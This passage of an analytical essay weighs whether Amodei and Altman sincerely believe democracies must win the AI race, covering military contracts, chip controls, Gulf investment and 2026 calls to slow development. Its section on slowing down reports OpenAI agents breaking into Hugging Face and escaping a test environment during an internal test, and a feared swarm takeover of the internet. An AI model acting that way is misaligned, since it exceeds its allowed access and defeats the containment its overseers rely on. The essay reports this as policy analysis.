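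Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Joelle Pineau, one of its research leaders, doubted that ChatBIT had achieved much, because its makers had added only 100,000 records of military dialogue, "a drop in the ocean" for such a model. Reuters could not confirm what the tool could do, and the paper did not say whether anyone was using it. The report showed that Chinese military researchers were interested in Llama, but not that Meta had made China's army noticeably stronger.

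Three days later, on 4 November, Meta exempted American security agencies and their contractors from its ban. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, by Meta's president of global affairs (Clegg, 2024), listed 14 partners, including Palantir, Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Microsoft. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

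Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, pointed out that Meta could hardly have assembled so many partners in a few days, which suggests that the announcement was not simply damage control. The Reuters journalists had asked Meta for comment shortly before their story came out, which might have influenced the date or wording of the announcement, but some of the partners were already building on Llama.

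Meta had an older reason to show that open models helped American forces. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the Reuters report by calling for the ENFORCE Act. According to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), this bill could have stopped American developers from publishing model weights at all. Meta does not charge for Llama, so it stood to make little money directly from the agencies, but a ban on publishing weights would have ended its whole approach to AI.

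Clegg cited the race with China to defend that approach. He predicted that one open model would become a global standard, as the operating systems Linux and Android had, and wrote that America and "the wider democratic world" would benefit if American open models beat China's. Zuckerberg made much the same case in his 2026 essay.

The exception also made sense without this. Meta's ban applied to both the American and Chinese militaries, but only the American military was likely to obey it, so keeping the ban would have denied Llama to the Pentagon without stopping researchers in Beijing. If Meta wanted the American military to have at least the same access as China's, it had a good reason to change the rule.

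Meta soon gave the same permission to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely with the United States. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) announced in September 2025 that the company was adding France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, which it called "democratic allies", along with NATO and European Union institutions. The five countries' armed forces could already have downloaded Llama, as the Chinese researchers had, so they mainly gained legal permission and support.

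### Google's pledge and the people who had wanted it

Pressure from its employees had led Google to promise not to build weapons. In 2018 thousands of them protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. These ruled out weapons, and also surveillance that violated international norms. When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they had reportedly made it a condition that the military would not use its technology.

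In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. Google replied that it complied with its AI principles. In February 2025 it removed the list of things it would not do from the principles. The new version promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but left managers to judge whether the likely benefits of a project substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks.

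In the blog post explaining the change, Hassabis and Manyika called for democratic leadership in almost the same words as OpenAI's October statement, but listed "equality" instead of "fairness" among the guiding values. If the two companies had separately learned something alarming about China, they probably would not have described it so similarly. The similar wording fits better with both companies using language that officials already liked.

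The same vocabulary was useful to the companies with their own staff. When OpenAI announced the Anduril deal, employees objected on internal forums, according to The Decoder, which drew on messages seen by the *Washington Post*. They asked how OpenAI would keep the military from using its models against crewed aircraft. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer. OpenAI's leaders defended the partnership. The press release had promised "robust oversight" but did not say who would provide it.

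OpenAI's staff objected again in 2026, when the company made a new agreement with the Pentagon after the department's dispute with Anthropic. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, had resigned on "principle". But one current employee told KQ2 that many colleagues accepted the need to support the government as the United States competed with China, and complained instead that the company had rushed an important contract. If that employee was right, the race argument had persuaded many people at OpenAI that some defence work was legitimate, whereas Google's managers had failed to persuade their staff of this in 2018.

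OpenAI still uses this justification. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), it wrote that "democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people" and that AI must be used in ways that strengthen democratic accountability. That condition received less attention when the discussion was mainly about staying ahead of China.

### How much money was at stake?

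On 16 June 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". On 14 July it announced contracts with the same limit for Anthropic, Google and xAI. The table compares that limit with each company's annual revenue. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are annual rates based on recent months, and xAI's is a forecast that the press reported in June.

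| Company | Maximum value of contract | Annual revenue | Contract as a share of one year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million | About $10 billion (June 2025) | 2% |
| Anthropic | $200 million | About $4 billion (July 2025) | 5% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | $200 million | $350 billion (2024) | Less than 0.1% |
| xAI | $200 million | About $500 million (forecast for 2025) | 40% |

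These shares overstate what the contracts were worth because $200 million was a ceiling. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it awarded OpenAI's contract, and Anthropic's contract ran for two years.

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their policies in 2024, when they could not have known about these contracts and those on offer were smaller. In October 2024, Lazzaro reported that the Pentagon had 83 active contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each. Even the largest would have been less than 2% of OpenAI's revenue that year. A contract that size would have mattered more to Anthropic, which was much smaller, but neither company could have expected defence work to pay for its next model.

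Defence income also does not predict who took up race rhetoric. The 2025 contract was worth far more to xAI, relative to its size, than to any of the other companies, yet Musk had not made beating China a theme in 2024. He is an imperfect test case, though, because his rocket company, SpaceX, was already a large defence contractor and he did not need a new argument to get the Pentagon's attention.

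The companies may have cared more about future business. In a paper on defence technology for the think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. Most of that was for things other than advanced AI models, but it shows how much a trusted supplier could eventually earn. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for a token $1 for a year. Companies usually set such low prices to get customers used to a product, expecting to charge more later.

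Bego also argues that the relationship between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon has become ideological as well as commercial, with companies presenting themselves as defenders of American power. She warns that each side could come to depend on the other. The government's dependence might be worth more to a company like OpenAI than the contracts. Just one of the data centres Altman proposed at the White House in September 2024 would have cost $100 billion, as much as 500 of the Pentagon's contracts. Officials who relied on OpenAI's models would have had another reason to help it get the electricity, permits and export licences it wanted.

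The contracts were small, so defence income was probably not a main motive for any of these companies in 2024, although the hope of official goodwill may well have been one for OpenAI. The companies upset some of their employees for contracts they could have done without, which makes it somewhat easier to believe their leaders were sincere. But a leader who wanted the US government's help with a much larger project would also have made this choice.

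## Did the leaders later act as if they believed it?

The companies gave up so little by signing their first defence contracts that an opportunist could easily have done the same. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made choices about Chinese customers, Gulf money and the pace of their own research that involved larger sacrifices, and these choices are better evidence of what Amodei and Altman believe.

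An action is evidence of sincerity only if sincere leaders are more likely to take it than opportunists are. To use invented figures, if 90% of sincere leaders and 80% of opportunists would write an op-ed about democracy, writing one multiplies the odds that a leader is sincere by only 1.125 (90/80). If 50% of sincere leaders but only 10% of opportunists would turn away profitable Chinese customers, doing so multiplies the odds by five. In practice, it is hard to guess how many opportunists would take a given action. Turning customers away is weaker evidence if it also protects a company's secrets, because more opportunists would then do it.

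Amodei's actions in 2026 are evidence of what he believed that year. He may have believed the same thing in 2024, but people also come to believe arguments they first used for convenience.

### Chip controls after Washington changed its mind

Amodei's support for chip controls matched both parties' position in 2024, but it increasingly put him at odds with the White House after Trump returned to office. In April 2025 Anthropic asked the administration to keep and strengthen a Biden rule that limited chip sales to most of the world. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smuggling, and in May the administration scrapped the rule. That December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

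Six days before Trump's announcement, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate committee that chips and chipmaking tools were the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap. He criticised the Biden administration, in which he had served, for acting too slowly, which carried little risk in front of a Republican-led committee.

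Amodei was blunter about the sitting president's policy. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he compared exporting advanced Nvidia chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). Two months earlier, Nvidia, one of Anthropic's suppliers, had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company. He therefore had little to gain in the short term by criticising Nvidia and the White House so harshly.

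He had a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, but at Davos he claimed that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to them among business customers. If so, the controls were not yet winning it many sales. By July the company was more worried. In *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Seth (2026) reported that it wanted tighter controls because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. Anthropic thus supported controls both when it was comfortably ahead and when China was catching up. Both can be good reasons for controls, but it is hard to think of any level of Chinese progress that would have led Anthropic to ask for looser ones.

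Anthropic defied the White House on Chinese access to restricted chips, but it had many allies in Congress. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to stop Chinese companies from using those chips in data centres abroad.

### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

Anthropic's fullest statement of the case is *2028* (2026), published on 14 May. Like Altman's op-ed, it describes two futures. In the better one, the United States tightens its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and spread around the world because they are cheap. When it published the paper, Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead.

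Anthropic argued that a lead in chips compounds, because a company with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models can then do more of the work of building their successors. It cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate was that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry if controls were tightened.

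The paper cautions against the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. This is milder than Amodei's talk of a "runaway advantage" four months earlier. But a lead that compounds and that the United States has only a short time to secure is similar to a race with a finish line.

Anthropic also argued that a large lead would be safer. It expected that in a close race, companies would release models without enough testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It pointed out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In a test by CAISI, a DeepSeek model had complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

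These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models. They are less relevant to another of Anthropic's claims, that safety talks with China would go best if the United States were far ahead. A weaker rival may be more eager to negotiate, but it may also refuse any agreement that would keep it behind.

In the paper, Anthropic asked for policies that would also benefit the company, so the requests are weak evidence that its leaders believed democracies must win the AI race. It asked for a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal, which would protect its models, and for help selling American AI abroad, which would bring it customers.

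### Turning away Chinese customers and taking Gulf money

On 5 September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries where it does not sell Claude. American AI companies had already kept their products out of China itself, and OpenAI had blocked software developers there from using its models since July 2024. Chhabra said Anthropic was the only frontier company to extend the ban to Chinese-owned firms elsewhere.

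An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei later put the loss at "several hundred million". Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million to $300 million would have been 4% to 6% of it. Both estimates of the loss come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can check them.

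Anthropic said that such customers could use Claude to help build competing models through distillation, so the ban was also a way to protect its intellectual property. The company was short of computing power that summer and had begun limiting its heaviest users, so other customers probably took up some of the capacity the ban freed. Still, its main competitors also worried about distillation and did not go as far. The ban is the best single piece of evidence that someone at Anthropic was willing to give up business for the company's position on China.

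Three days before the ban, Anthropic had announced a $13 billion funding round whose investors included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money the year before. Amodei explained the change in a message to employees that *WIRED* obtained in July 2025. He wrote that investment from the Gulf would probably enrich dictators and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without that money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He concluded that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. In February 2026 MGX, the Emirati fund that had helped finance Stargate, co-led another Anthropic round.

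Amodei distinguished between accepting money from the Gulf and placing chips there. He still opposed large training centres in the region, because a government with AI hardware on its territory could use it for military power or as leverage over democracies. A shareholder with no say in the company could do neither. This distinction is reasonable and consistent with the entente strategy, which was always mainly about who controls the hardware. The distinction also suited Anthropic, which needed cash and had no plans for a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

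The message is valuable evidence because Amodei wrote it for colleagues, not for officials or the public. If he had been cynical about the argument, he would not have needed to apologise to his own staff for taking the money. The message also shows that he was willing to strengthen autocrats a little so that Anthropic could stay at the frontier. A company that believes its own success is good for democracy can justify almost any source of money in this way.

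### The quarrel with the Pentagon

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that its AI suppliers should allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Pete Hegseth, who ran the department, gave the company until 27 February to agree. On 26 February Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" do so. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that officials had reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

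Amodei was keeping to a position he had published a month earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he ruled out domestic mass surveillance. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought democracies might eventually need them, but that current models were not reliable enough. He also repeated that he wanted AI to help the United States defeat its autocratic adversaries.

The dispute is strong evidence that Amodei wasn't simply telling Washington what it wanted to hear, but it is less direct evidence of what he thought about China. Someone who cared only about beating China would have given the American military whatever it asked for. Amodei acted as if he believed both that democracies must win and that they must not use AI to become less democratic.

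Amodei may have gained something by refusing. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart within days, and some of his employees would have been angry if he had given in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits had chosen Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He was praising such practices, but his remark also implies that a stand on principle can bring benefits that partly offset the harm it does to the company. He could hardly have counted on those benefits in February, when the threatened penalty was so large.

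Altman announced OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. He said it included the same two limits, but it allowed all lawful uses and relied on existing law and OpenAI's technical safeguards to enforce the limits. After criticism from employees and the public, he renegotiated it to forbid surveillance of Americans more clearly, and admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The agreement is consistent with a belief that democracies needed the best AI, but also with a wish to win a customer that Anthropic had lost.

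### "Democratic AI" in Abu Dhabi

Altman's conduct abroad is better evidence of whether he believed democracies had to win. On 7 May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres and adopt its products. OpenAI said the programme was for countries that wanted to build on "democratic AI rails", and its definition of democratic AI included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Two weeks later it announced the first partner, the United Arab Emirates, where people cannot vote out their rulers.

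The partners planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. G42, which had worried American officials in 2023, would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would run it. The Emirates also agreed to invest in American data centres. Altman had wanted a deal like this since he first took his infrastructure plan to the Gulf. The administration had just withdrawn the chip rule that would have made it harder.

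OpenAI's defence is that such countries will otherwise turn to China, as Altman warned the White House in 2024. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, he has also said that a technology carries values, so spreading the democratic version abroad is itself a security measure.

The defence would be stronger if China had been able to make a comparable offer. On the figures Anthropic cited, Huawei's output was far below Nvidia's, so China had few chips to spare. But Anthropic warned that China could export its older chips if its own companies could buy, smuggle or rent enough American ones. Altman's argument about the Gulf therefore becomes more convincing if Washington lets China have more American chips, which Anthropic was trying to prevent.

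The claim about values is harder to accept. Hosting a model trained in California doesn't make a government more accountable to voters, though the model may well give franker answers than a Chinese one. The Emirates could use American AI to watch dissidents unless OpenAI or the US government stopped them. OpenAI's programme also has democratic partners, including Norway and Britain, but by starting with the Emirates, OpenAI showed that "democratic" referred to the supplier and that customers didn't have to be democracies.

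In 2026, Altman again described a contest between democracies and autocracies. The Next Web contrasts his emphasis on spreading AI with Amodei's on withholding chips. It sees self-interest in both positions, because OpenAI benefits if the world wants American models and Anthropic benefits if the world values caution. It also notes that OpenAI, which had released two open-weight models in August 2025, did not join other companies in signing a letter supporting American open models.

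### The proposals to slow down

In the autumn of 2026 both leaders began asking for slower or more limited AI development, which seems to contradict the argument that democracies must hurry. One new reason was that in July, during an internal test, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had described a view that racing "at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes.

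Amodei cited the same incident that month in his first essay on pacing. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies then coordinate their pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

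Both companies went further on 30 November.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | A law requiring risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, with limits on how fast AI can improve itself | Limits, agreed among AI companies, on how far AI can exceed human ability |
| Action by the company itself | Delaying model training | Pausing training and tests of its most capable models in September |
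| Answer to rivals who carry on | Export controls, along with US–China coordination on safety | Shared rules, so that careful companies do not fall behind |
| Main gap | How to check that China is complying | Where the first limit should be, and who would enforce it |

Amodei said the most about China. In Part 2 he rejected a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted the United States to work with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also argued that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that he backed three bills on chips.

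This is consistent with the 2024 argument, because Amodei had always wanted a lead partly so that democracies would have time to be careful, and now he wanted to use it that way. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but in May Anthropic had put the American lead at only "at least several months". A country six months ahead cannot slow down by a year without falling behind, unless its rival also slows down. Amodei's plan therefore needs tighter chip controls to lengthen the lead, an agreement with China, or both.

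Amodei's critics disagree about which half of his plan is wrong. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected to slowing down at all. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, so a deal with China is probably essential. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. So even he accepts a version of Amodei's premise, but before acting on it he would test whether China is willing to stop.

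The training delay that Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* is modest evidence of Amodei's sincerity. A company risks little by asking for coordinated limits if they bind its competitors too, and Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". But a company that delays alone gives its competitors time they can use. Mowshowitz, however, doubts Amodei's wider claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. He thinks it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it had no real choice.

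Altman's position changed more than Amodei's. On 23 September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that no person, company "or country" should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). He wanted international standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. He also denied that OpenAI was "locked in a race" that would force it into rash decisions (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). He said companies in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone if AI was to be democratic. This was closer to how he had used "democratic" in May 2023, to describe how people should set limits on AI rather than which countries should win.

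In November Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) describes their two principles, which were that limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that companies should prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Neither principle depends on a lead over China. But Altman had not dropped the national argument altogether, since OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

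This change could plausibly have been sincere or tactical. OpenAI had just lost control of some of its agents, which would alarm anyone, and Constantin reports the company's claim that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But the pause followed an agent's escape from a test environment, when carrying on as normal would have been hard to defend. Altman was also speaking to the UN, where an appeal for an American victory would have been poorly received. OpenAI had published its proposed standards two days earlier, just after talks between the United States and China, as Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI risks*. Still, Altman was not simply following the White House, because Trump had told the UN the day before that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI. ABC News noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic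 had released new models in the week after their first calls for a slower pace.

### What Amodei's and Altman's conduct rules out

Amodei's conduct is strong evidence that he doesn't talk about democracy only to please whoever governs in Washington. He kept asking for chip controls after the president had begun to loosen them, and he refused the Pentagon when he knew it would punish him. The argument is also unlikely to be only marketing, because Anthropic gave up some sales for it. But almost everything he did also helped Anthropic in some way, by protecting its models, holding back competitors or attracting staff, so his interests may still have shaped his beliefs. The Gulf investments are the clearest case where avoiding help to autocrats conflicted with keeping Anthropic at the frontier, and he chose the latter.

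Altman made an absolute monarchy the first partner in a programme for democratic AI, so he cannot have meant his op-ed's division between democratic and authoritarian AI as a rule about whom to work with. He may still sincerely believe the narrower claim that American companies should supply the world's AI before Chinese ones do. Nearly everything OpenAI did abroad fits that belief, but it fits a plan to sell as much AI as possible just as well. Altman has not publicly faced a choice in which holding China back would have made OpenAI smaller, so his actions reveal much less about his beliefs than Amodei's do.
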